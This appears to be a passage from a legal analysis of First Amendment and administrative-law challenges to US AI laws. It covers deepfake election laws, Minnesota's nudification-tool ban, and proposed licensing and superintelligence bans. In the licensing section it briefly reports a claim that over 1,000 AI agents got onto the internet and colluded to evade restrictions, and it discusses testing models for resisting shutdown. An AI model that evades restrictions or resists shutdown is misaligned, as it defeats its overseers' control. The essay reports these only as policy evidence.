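The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University that often opposes government regulation of speech, supports California partly for this reason. The institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens", and that courts should relax their review of laws that promote the flow of accurate information about products. Stephany Kim, one of its lawyers, says in the institute's *Public Needs Greater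 Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building these systems should not also be "deciding what the public gets to know about them". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls transparency a prerequisite for "democratic oversight".

xAI also appeals to self-government. Its lawyers argue that freedom of speech includes the choice of "what not to say", and they quote *Moody* for the rule that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A government that can demand an account of a company's sources can use the answers to lean on the company, even if the statute threatens nothing. A newspaper would have an overwhelming case against a law that made it publish a summary of where its reporters got their information, and AI models increasingly do some of a newspaper's work.

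The danger is real, but AB 2013 is a weak example of it. Every developer must answer the same twelve questions, whatever its model's politics, and most of the answers reveal nothing about the developer's beliefs. xAI would have a much better case if California demanded the political leaning of each source, or if officials threatened developers whose summaries they disliked. It could then bring a new challenge with evidence of how the state had used the law.

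The Knight Institute's argument that voters need this information to govern AI creates a difficulty for California, the side it supports. The easier First Amendment tests apply only to commercial speech, so California has to defend AB 2013 as a law that informs consumers. The more it stresses the needs of voters, the more the summaries look like speech about public affairs, which the Constitution protects most strongly. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit treated required reports on content moderation as noncommercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found the requirement likely unconstitutional. SB 53 is harder to defend as consumer information, because its reports are also meant to protect millions of people who will never buy a frontier model and can act on what they read only as citizens.

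## Laws against AI deepfakes and nudification tools

AB 2013 is still in force, but federal judges have blocked four state laws about election deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos of things that never happened. A fifth law, Minnesota's ban on tools that undress people in photographs, remains in force because a federal judge refused to block it in July and September 2026. All five laws affect what people may make or share, so they interfere with speech more directly than AB 2013's requirement to publish a summary.

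| Law blocked | What it restricted | Who sued | Ground for the ruling | The order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839 | Sharing realistic fakes likely to hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in an election | Christopher Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who make political satire | First Amendment, under strict scrutiny; vagueness | Permanent, August 2025; protects the three challengers |
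| California's AB 2655 | Large platforms' freedom to leave up deepfakes of candidates | X Corp., Rumble and others | Preemption by a federal statute | Permanent, August 2025; protects X Corp. and Rumble |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | Recklessly sharing deceptive advertisements that might hurt a candidate or change votes | The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident | First Amendment, under strict scrutiny | Permanent, January 2026 |
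| Montana's SB 25 | Using AI to misrepresent candidates in campaign advertisements | A political committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel | First Amendment, under strict scrutiny | Preliminary, September 2026; protects the two challengers |

### The Harris parody and California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", a video that used an AI imitation of the vice president's voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". The legislature passed two bills on the subject, Newsom signed them on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day. Two weeks later Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked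 nearly all of AB 2839, one of the two laws. His *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) recounts these events.

AB 2839 applied to anyone who knowingly and maliciously shared a realistic fake of a candidate that was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that might falsely undermine confidence in a result. The restrictions began 120 days before an election, and some lasted for 60 days after it. Anyone who received such a fake could sue whoever shared it. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label throughout, in letters as large as the largest text in the video.

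Mendez gave his full reasons a year later, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). California accepted that its law had to pass at least strict scrutiny. It argued that the fakes resembled defamation or fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or been harmed by it, and that defamation law lets only the injured person sue, not everyone who saw the statement.

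He did agree that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters had received robocalls in a fake version of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote. The state's expert also had research showing that deepfakes can change how people vote and whether they trust the result. The law failed because Mendez thought California had less restrictive ways to protect elections. He suggested several:

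- relying on existing laws against defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement;
- forbidding only lies about when, where and how to vote, or false speech that actually interferes with voting;
- letting only candidates who had suffered harm sue;
- paying for public education, or leaving the work to fact-checkers.

Some of these would do less than he implied. A defamation suit rarely ends before polling day. A ban on lies about voting procedures might not have covered the New Hampshire robocall, since it mainly deceived people about who was speaking. A law against actual interference with voting would fit better, but someone would have to prove that the call had kept voters at home.

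California's expert also said deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. The challengers' expert replied that X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, and xAI's chatbot Grok were already flagging false material on a large scale. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, welcomes this part of the ruling and advises states to prefer such private remedies. But a tool that corrects many posts may still reach most viewers of a particular fake too late. Mendez did not need to decide how well the tools worked, because strict scrutiny required California to prove the alternatives would fail, and it had not shown it had tried them. xAI wanted Judge Bernal to place the same burden on the state in the AB 2013 case, but he did not.

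Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague. A fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might please her supporters but alienate other voters, so nobody can know in advance whether it would hurt her chances. When he asked whether the Harris parody that had prompted the law violated it, the state's lawyer took no position.

The judge held that AB 2839 was invalid in all its applications, but his final order only bars the attorney general and the secretary of state from enforcing it against the three challengers. Another satirist could cite his reasoning in their defence but could not rely on the order. The order also does not stop private citizens from suing under the law.

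The other bill, AB 2655, would have made large platforms take down deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). The platforms argued that this violated their freedom of speech, but Mendez never ruled on that argument. He held instead that the bill conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*). Because the ruling rested on a federal statute, Congress could revive laws like AB 2655 by amending Section 230 in an ordinary vote.

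California has asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655. The challengers filed their answer in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. They defend the ruling on Section 230 but also ask the court to hold that the law violates the First Amendment. If the court rules for them only on Section 230, the constitutional question will stay open.

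### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 reached further than AB 2839 in one respect. It prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive advertisements that risked harming a candidate's reputation or prospects or "changing the voting behavior of voters", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Campaign advertisements are meant to change how people vote, so the last phrase excluded almost nothing, and the only real limit was the definition of deceptive material.

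Judge Shanlyn Park found that the act discriminated by content and by speaker and was therefore presumptively invalid (The Washington Times, 2026). She also objected that, because the act did not require actual harm, officials would have to estimate the risk each advertisement posed. She wrote that this estimate would rest on the "value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency", according to Fox News. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) says that Act 191 made such speech a crime and that Park blocked the law permanently.

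Montana officials had begun applying the law before the challengers sued. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, sent flyers with photographs of candidates doctored to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who told the committee he was investigating and set a deadline for its reply. The committee and Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sued in May 2026. The commissioner then said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters held that this did not end the case, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

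Watters found on 16 September that the law probably violated the First Amendment. She agreed that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but thought the law was too broad for that purpose. Her order allowed the committee to use the advertisements it had planned for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The order protects only the committee and Bartel, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally may not extend such orders to people who have not sued.

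### Candidates as regulators of their critics

Ely wanted judges to intervene when people in power interfere with the process voters use to replace them. These cases fit his theory better than any company's challenge to a safety law. Legislators run for office, and the laws they wrote controlled what other people could say about candidates. In California, Governor Newsom had demanded a ban in response to a video mocking his party's presidential candidate, and Kohls and the Babylon Bee also made fake advertisements mocking Newsom himself.

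AB 2839 also treated praise and criticism differently. A campaign volunteer could have shared a fake video of a candidate rescuing a child from a flood, because it would have helped the candidate, but an opponent who shared a fake of the same candidate running away could have been sued. Candidates could publish labelled deepfakes of themselves, while a critic's labelled deepfake of a candidate was exempt only if it was satire. Mendez considered the first difference viewpoint discrimination and the second speaker discrimination. He held that a law with such defects would fail even if all the speech it covered were otherwise unprotected.

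Ely's argument does not depend on proof that legislators meant to protect themselves. California could object that nobody had proved such a motive and that AB 2839 protected challengers as well as incumbents, but politicians still have an interest in limiting attacks on politicians, and voters who want the limits removed have to act through an election held under those limits. Even Waldron, who would leave most disputes about rights to legislatures, does so on the assumption that democratic institutions are in good order, which includes free criticism of candidates.

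The states' reply is also based on democracy. Someone who stays home because a deepfake of the president told her to has lost her chance to vote, and no official has benefited from silencing anyone. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported AB 2839, argues in *California Court Decision Misses the Mark on the Threat of Political Deepfakes* that the fundamental problem with deepfakes goes beyond false claims, because they appear to show the candidate in person. A voter who reads that a candidate took a bribe can ask how the writer knows, but she has less reason to doubt what looks like a recording of him taking it.

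Ely's theory can accommodate that reply only for some kinds of deception. A judge who follows Ely should welcome a law against tricking people out of their votes, because it keeps the political process open. The same judge should be much more suspicious of a law against making candidates look bad, even if it covers only fakes, because it requires officials to decide which attacks on politicians go too far.

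Montana's flyers fall between these two examples. Most viewers would recognize the Harris parody as a joke after a few seconds, but someone who glanced at a photograph of a local candidate with a pride flag might well take it as evidence of his views. The candidate could still respond with his own flyer, which is probably a better remedy than asking a state commissioner to judge the picture during the campaign, though it works less well if the fake arrives the day before the vote.

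### Labels instead of bans

A label burdens speech less than a ban does, because it leaves the message in circulation and tells viewers something true about it. Mendez recognised this in 2024, writing that a labelling rule could be constitutional if drafted narrowly enough. California's rule failed because the required text would have filled the whole screen in many videos. He left one part of AB 2839 in force because he thought it reasonable on its face. That part required audio recordings to carry a spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between.

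In 2025 he went further and struck down the rule on audio as well, because it applied only to recordings that candidates made of themselves. He also wrote that a compulsory label on satire would "kill the joke". California asked him to apply the more lenient test that courts use for disclosures about campaign money. He refused, citing *X Corp. v. Bonta* for the rule that even a transparency measure must pass strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech.

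The claim that a label kills the joke goes too far, at least for this video. Kohls had put the word "PARODY" in its title, and it still found an enormous audience. A title may not stay with a video when people repost it, so a state has some reason to want a small notice in the picture itself. Mendez's stronger point was that, with the size rule removed, California would have unfairly required labels on jokes but not on fakes made to deceive.

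A better law would require a short notice on all realistic AI-generated media about candidates, regardless of who posts it or whether it helps or hurts the candidate. That would avoid the problems of size, viewpoint and speaker that defeated California's law. Montana's law fell short because it required disclaimers only on negative political advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). An even-handed rule would still have to pass strict scrutiny in Mendez's court, but the state could defend it by showing that fakes mislead fewer people when they carry a notice.

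### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 applies to companies that supply the technology, whereas the election laws concerned people who share fakes and the platforms that host them. It bans tools that add a realistic "intimate part" to a picture of a person when the original did not show one. A company can owe up to $500,000 each time somebody accesses, downloads or uses such a tool. Every legislator but one voted for the bill.

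xAI, whose Grok can edit photographs, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company did not dispute that Minnesota may try to reduce the number of such images, but said that the law covered far too much. Its brief, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes, lists what the legislature left out:

- the law applies even if the person in the picture agreed;
- a company can be liable without knowing what its user did;
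- it makes no difference whether anybody ever shares the picture;
- a company that polices misuse gets no protection for doing so;
- the law makes no exception for art, medicine, politics, science, religion or education.

Minnesota's law takes its definition of intimate parts from the state's criminal code on sexual assault, and that definition includes the inner thigh. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator who dislikes both Musk and AI tools, says Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked it to show her in a bikini. xAI says the law could also cover pictures of shirtless men.

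These omissions matter because of *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against sharing intimate images without consent, partly because the law required intent and lack of consent and exempted speech such as journalism. Techdirt regards the decision as drafting instructions that the legislature ignored. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of HF 1606 but concluded that the final one did not balance free speech against the victims' need for a remedy. The federal Justice Department supported xAI.

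Minnesota says its law is narrowly tailored, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026), and there are good reasons for some of the omissions. The law in *Casillas* punished people for sharing images, whereas HF 1606 is meant to stop tools from producing them at all. A rule that applied only after someone had shared an image would defeat that purpose. A company also cannot easily check whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a simple exemption for consent might make the ban ineffective. But these reasons do not justify covering inner thighs, or making a company with good safeguards owe as much as one that advertises its tool for abuse.

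### The refusal to block the ban

Judge Donovan Frank has not ruled on any of those arguments. On 31 July he declined to block the law immediately, noting that xAI had asked for an order nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. He wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, again mainly because of the delay, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The company appealed the same day.

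Frank also relied on evidence of harm in his order, which is quoted in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). RAINN, which campaigns against sexual violence, had given legislators a study of pictures that people made in the first eleven days after a social media site launched an editing tool. About 65 per cent of the pictures, or some three million, were photorealistic sexualised images, made at a rate of 190 a minute. About 23,000 of these showed children. Frank found that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply".

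Techdirt objects that Frank treated the loss of free speech as less serious because xAI had delayed. Other judges have been stricter with the state. Mendez blocked AB 2839 on the principle that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms is an irreparable injury. Kohls had sued within hours of the signing, so delay was not an issue in his case. But Watters granted the Montana committee an injunction even though it had waited ten weeks after filing suit to ask for one.

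Frank's reasoning was sound in July, when xAI wanted a decision within two days and had created much of the urgency itself. It was weaker by September, because both sides had submitted their arguments and xAI's whole delay had come before the law could penalize it. A company's willingness to wait for a penalty to take effect is weak evidence of how much the penalty will hurt it afterwards. Adults who wanted to make lawful pictures of themselves also had no part in the delay.

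xAI's conduct better justifies the refusal. The company had told the court that the threat of fines would force it to restrict Grok's image editing, but Techdirt found no announcement of restrictions after the law took effect. A judge could reasonably want evidence of what the law had changed before setting it aside.

Frank also mentioned that Minnesota had passed the law "democratically and nearly unanimously". A large majority does not make a statute constitutional, and Hawaii or California could have said something similar about their elected legislatures. But on Ely's account, the support for HF 1606 is less suspect because the law mainly protects private people from strangers. Where it would protect politicians from crude parody, it raises the same concern as the election laws. Bickel might have approved of the outcome because he wanted judges to avoid deciding constitutional questions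 too early. Waiting, however, leaves both the legislature and the company not knowing whether the law is valid, while the fines remain in force.

### From campaign videos to advanced models

Opponents of AI regulation can cite the rulings by Mendez, Park and Watters, but these would be of limited help to a frontier developer. AB 2839, Act 191 and SB 25 restricted what people could say about candidates, and two of the three judges found that the laws treated criticism worse than praise. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights does neither. The AB 2655 ruling is even less relevant, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for material other people create, and it is doubtful that this includes what a company's own model writes.

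Some of the reasoning could carry over to laws about dangerous outputs. Mendez distrusted a law that punished speech for being "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and safety laws also act before harm occurs. A ban on instructions for making listed nerve agents would be far clearer than a ban on answers that "may contribute to a disaster," which would leave a developer guessing much as AB 2839 did. SB 53 is also more definite than the election laws, because a developer can dispute how likely an accident is but not whether it would kill more than fifty people.

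The Minnesota case could matter more to AI companies, because HF 1606 makes the supplier of a model responsible for what users do with it. If the delay does not decide the appeal, the court may have to consider whether a state can hold a company liable for an image it did not know about and had tried to prevent. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of liability for booksellers in *Smith v. California*. If judges extended the rule to image tools, a state seeking to punish developers for catastrophic misuse would probably have to show that they knew of the danger or had failed to take reasonable precautions.

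## Licences, release approval and bans for advanced models

Minnesota lets a company release an image editor and fines it afterwards if people use the tool to undress someone in an image. Under a licensing law, a company could not release an advanced model until an official had approved it. Congress has not passed such a law for AI, and no American court has ruled on one.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply, so nobody tested it in court. President Trump later signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Companies have little reason to sue over these reviews because they are voluntary (Roll Call, 2026).

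### What Congress has considered

The proposal with the most powerful backers comes from Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft, according to Semafor, but the senators had published no text when Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarised what people close to the talks had told Reuters. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

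*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the negotiators were still debating how much power the government should have. The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump had already said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign a bill.

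The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The act would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti explains in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

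The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes six "precursor" characteristics from the bill. A system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Casar said in November that he wanted a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

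An older bill is closer to an ordinary licence. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval (Reason, 2025). Developers that did not comply would owe at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to the Commerce Committee that month. A year later, Congress still had no timetable for voting on it, Sanders's proposal or Senator John Kennedy's bill requiring a way to switch AI systems off, as Stanciuc notes in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

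### Why judges distrust permission to speak

A prior restraint is a rule that forbids expression, or requires official permission for it, before it takes place. England required printers to obtain licences until 1695, and the American founders knew that history. The Supreme Court treats prior restraints as the most suspect kind of speech regulation and presumes them invalid.

Licensing is dangerous partly because of the licensor's incentives. An official who approves something harmful may lose her job, but few people notice when she blocks something harmless, since the public never sees it. She can also suppress a work by not acting on the application. A prosecutor who wants to punish a publication has to persuade a jury, and by then readers have had a chance to judge the work for themselves. Bickel later wrote that a criminal statute chills speech but a prior restraint freezes it. In 1971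 he had argued the Pentagon Papers case for *The New York Times*, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the paper from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets out what a licensing scheme needs if it covers protected speech. Ronald Freedman ran a cinema in Baltimore and showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed his conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards:

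- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The exhibitor need not prove that it does.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or ask a court to forbid the showing.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court does not require all of this for every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a rule requiring permits for large gatherings in a park, although the city did not have to go to court when it refused one. The rule applied equally to political rallies and family picnics, so the Court required only clear standards and a chance to appeal.

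The difference matters for the Senate draft. Rozen reports that the negotiators discussed involving federal courts when the government wants to block a release, and that companies could challenge a decision in court. If *Freedman* applies in full, the government would have to go to a judge itself, quickly, and prove its case, because giving the developer a right to sue afterwards would not be enough. If *Thomas* is the better comparison, the government could refuse the release first and leave the developer to appeal.

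### Encryption code and the hydrogen bomb

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a 1990s encryption case, shows how a licensing scheme can fail even when the government has a serious reason for it. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The government treated posting it online as an export, which required a licence. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would conflict with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline for answering, and the applicant could not ask a court to review a refusal.

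Two of the three appeals judges held that the scheme was an invalid prior restraint. They objected to the officials' unlimited discretion and the lack of *Freedman*'s safeguards, so the government might have saved the scheme by adding deadlines, standards and judicial review. They stressed that they were ruling on source code that programmers read, and did not hold that all software is expressive. Model weights are more like the compiled program that a computer runs, which the judges did not discuss. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding.

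*Bernstein* would therefore help a developer challenge a rule about releasing weights most if the secretary could refuse permission on vague grounds and with no time limit, and much less if Congress named the forbidden capabilities and set a deadline. A federal trial judge in Washington had already sided with the government in a very similar dispute, *Karn v. Department of State* (1996). An engineer was free to export a book of printed encryption programs but needed a licence to export a disk containing the same programs. The judge upheld the requirement, reasoning that the government was controlling the disk because of what it could do, not because of the ideas it expressed.

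In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction against a magazine article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the principles from unclassified sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish his account in plain English. Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows injunctions against disclosing secret data on nuclear weapons, whereas no statute had authorised one in the Pentagon Papers case. He accepted that the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anybody build one at home. He wrote that a wrong decision against the magazine would infringe a cherished right, but a wrong decision against the government might lead to nuclear war.

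The government abandoned the case that September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The magazine published the article in its November issue. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so *Progressive* shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint to prevent a possible catastrophe, but it does not bind other judges.

In one respect, the government could make a stronger case against releasing weights than it made against Morland's article. A country with his article still needed physicists, factories and plutonium. A model might supply some of the missing expertise by answering questions and correcting mistakes, and if the weights were public, anyone could remove the developer's safeguards. But the government would have to prove this about the particular model, including that it helped more than models already in circulation. *Progressive*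 also shows that a restraint can be short-lived. An order against the developer achieves little once somebody posts copies of the weights abroad.

### Drugs, aircraft and draft cards

The opposite argument starts from the approvals that governments already require. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration finds it safe and effective. Regulators also approve aircraft designs and license nuclear reactors, and people don't generally call a refusal censorship, even though a reactor design contains many scientific ideas. Regulators review software too. The Federal Aviation Administration will not certify an airliner whose flight-control code fails its requirements, even though programmers wrote that code and can read it.

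*United States v. O'Brien* (1968) extends this argument to conduct that also expresses something. David O'Brien was convicted under a federal law against destroying draft cards after he burned his to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court upheld his conviction under a form of intermediate scrutiny. The government must have the power to regulate the conduct, and the rule must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The rule must also limit expression no more than that interest requires. The law met this test because the draft system relied on people keeping their cards, whatever they thought about the war.

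O'Brien also pointed out that members of Congress had denounced protesters when they passed the law. The Court held that what some legislators may have wanted was not a reason to strike down an otherwise valid statute. A developer challenging a neutral testing rule would face the same obstacle if its best evidence was a senator's complaint about chatbots' political opinions.

The sponsors of the superintelligence ban mostly give reasons of the kind *O'Brien* allows. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites AI systems that hacked other companies, and more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found a way onto the internet and worked together to evade restrictions. These dangers do not depend on a reader believing what a model writes. But the sponsors also warn that AI could help create biological weapons, which a model may do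 by explaining something to a person.

Licences for professionals seem a closer comparison than licences for aircraft, because therapists and lawyers work mostly in words. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) limits how far a legislature can rely on this comparison. Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, sued. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the law as applied to her regulated her speech based on viewpoint, because she could affirm a client's identity but could not help the client try to change it. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

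In *Chiles*, the Court left states free to require counsellors to have training and a licence. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a viewpoint-neutral law restricting what therapists say would raise a harder question. Under *Chiles*, a legislature cannot turn an AI system's advice into conduct by calling it treatment or a product. A licensing rule that rejected chatbots for giving one side of a medical controversy would be very hard to defend, but the decision provides little basis for challenging a requirement to test whether a model can hack into a power station.

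### One rule under both lines

Suppose Congress requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to submit it to the Commerce Department before release. The department tests whether the model can give substantial help with biological weapons, break into protected computers without human direction, or resist being shut down. If the model fails, the secretary may forbid its release, whether as an online service or as published weights.

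| Issue | If the rule is a licence to speak | If the rule regulates conduct under *O'Brien* |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for refusing | A grave and specific harm that milder measures would not prevent | An important interest unrelated to expression |
| Going to court | The government must sue, promptly, and prove its case | The developer can appeal after a refusal |
| Time for testing | Short and fixed in advance | As long as a reasonable test takes |

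The compute threshold should cause little trouble under either approach, because it measures how much computing went into a model, regardless of the views the model's output expresses. A developer could object that compute predicts danger poorly, since a smaller model may be more capable than a larger one, but *O'Brien* does not require the government to draw a perfect line. Strict scrutiny becomes a problem only if the rule restricts speech.

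A judge should consider the tests separately. Breaking into a computer and resisting shutdown are things a system does, so *O'Brien* fits those tests well. The biological test measures what a user could learn from the system's answers, so a judge should treat that part as a restriction on speech, for the reasons given earlier about instructions for a nerve agent. The government's interest would plainly be compelling, and the dispute would be about whether a measure less restrictive than a refusal would work.

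For an online service, measures short of refusing release might often be enough. The government could require the developer to block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and suspend accounts. None of these safeguards works once the weights are published, so the government can more easily show that a refusal is necessary when a developer wants to publish them. But that is also when the developer has its best claim to be communicating with other researchers. A court could reasonably uphold the refusal for the weights and order the department to allow an online service with safeguards.

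The official's discretion is the weakest part of the rule. If the statute said only that she may block "unsafe" models, she could hold up one that criticised the president and cite safety as the reason. The statute could make that harder by tying refusals to the listed tests, requiring publication of the results, and setting a deadline after which the developer could release the model unless a judge had intervened.

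A deadline carries a risk that the Court did not have to consider in *Freedman*. A cinema that shows an obscene film for a week does limited harm, and the state can still stop the next showing. If the department runs out of time and the developer publishes weights that help people make a pathogen, nobody can recall them. That is a good reason for a longer deadline, perhaps several months for a difficult model, but not for having none, because the secretary could then block a release indefinitely without ever refusing it.

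### Bans on building a model

Unlike a licence, a ban on developing superintelligence leaves a company no official whose permission it can seek, and it applies before there is anything to publish. To the extent that training a model is conduct, a court would apply at most the *O'Brien* test, and might apply only rational-basis review. A researcher could answer that a ban on creating a model also prevents its publication. That argument is stronger against the act's pause on advanced development, which could stop ordinary chatbots from improving, than against its ban on systems able to overthrow a government.

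The precursor list is the more immediate weakness. People must be able to tell what a criminal law forbids, but developers would have to guess when a model "greatly" accelerates research. The bill also punishes reckless violations, so an honest mistake about the threshold could lead to prison if a jury thought the developer had ignored an obvious risk. Reason points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use.

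That reach, which Reason treats as a defect, is not by itself unconstitutional. Legislatures may ban products that people already own. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas prohibit the making of beer without compensating a man whose brewery lost most of its value. Congress can ban current models in plain terms if it wants to, and a law that named measurable abilities would be much safer from constitutional challenge than one that relied on the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence.

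### The agency that would say no

Even a scheme that satisfies the First Amendment needs an agency to run it, so a developer could also challenge it under administrative law. Mark and Scher (2025) group the litigation risks for limits on AI development under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, and conclude that lawmakers can regulate effectively if they prepare for such challenges. In an administrative law challenge, the developer would argue that the agency had claimed a power Congress never gave it, or that Congress had delegated too much power to the agency, rather than that Congress lacked the power to act.

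Suppose the licensing statute covers models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and a developer uses half its computing to make synthetic data for the model to learn from. The department counts that computing toward the limit, but the developer says it is not training. For forty years after *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the department would probably have won, because courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Justice John Paul Stevens defended this rule on democratic grounds, reasoning that agencies answer to an elected president, while judges "have no constituency".

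*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that rule. Fishing companies had objected to paying for the government observers on their boats, because the statute did not clearly specify who should pay. The Court held 6–3 that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's view but need not accept it. In the example, the judge would decide whether making synthetic data counts as training.

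Congress can still give the department that choice. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a statute may expressly let an agency define a term, or may use a flexible word such as "reasonable". He added that a judge should then check only whether the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The duty of care in the Senate draft would probably leave the department such room. When the Court heard the case, Justice Kagan used a future AI statute as an example and said that Congress could hardly see a week ahead on the subject.

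The major questions doctrine is a stronger limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had interpreted a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act as allowing it to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal, and the Court found that Congress had not clearly given it that power.

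This doctrine would matter most if Congress did nothing and a president tried to license models under an old law. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. If a later president used the same act to forbid releases, a developer would probably win by arguing that Congress, which passed the act with steel and the Korean War in mind, had not authorised a licensing system for AI. A new statute with explicit wording, such as "the secretary may forbid the release of a model that fails these tests", would largely remove the problem.

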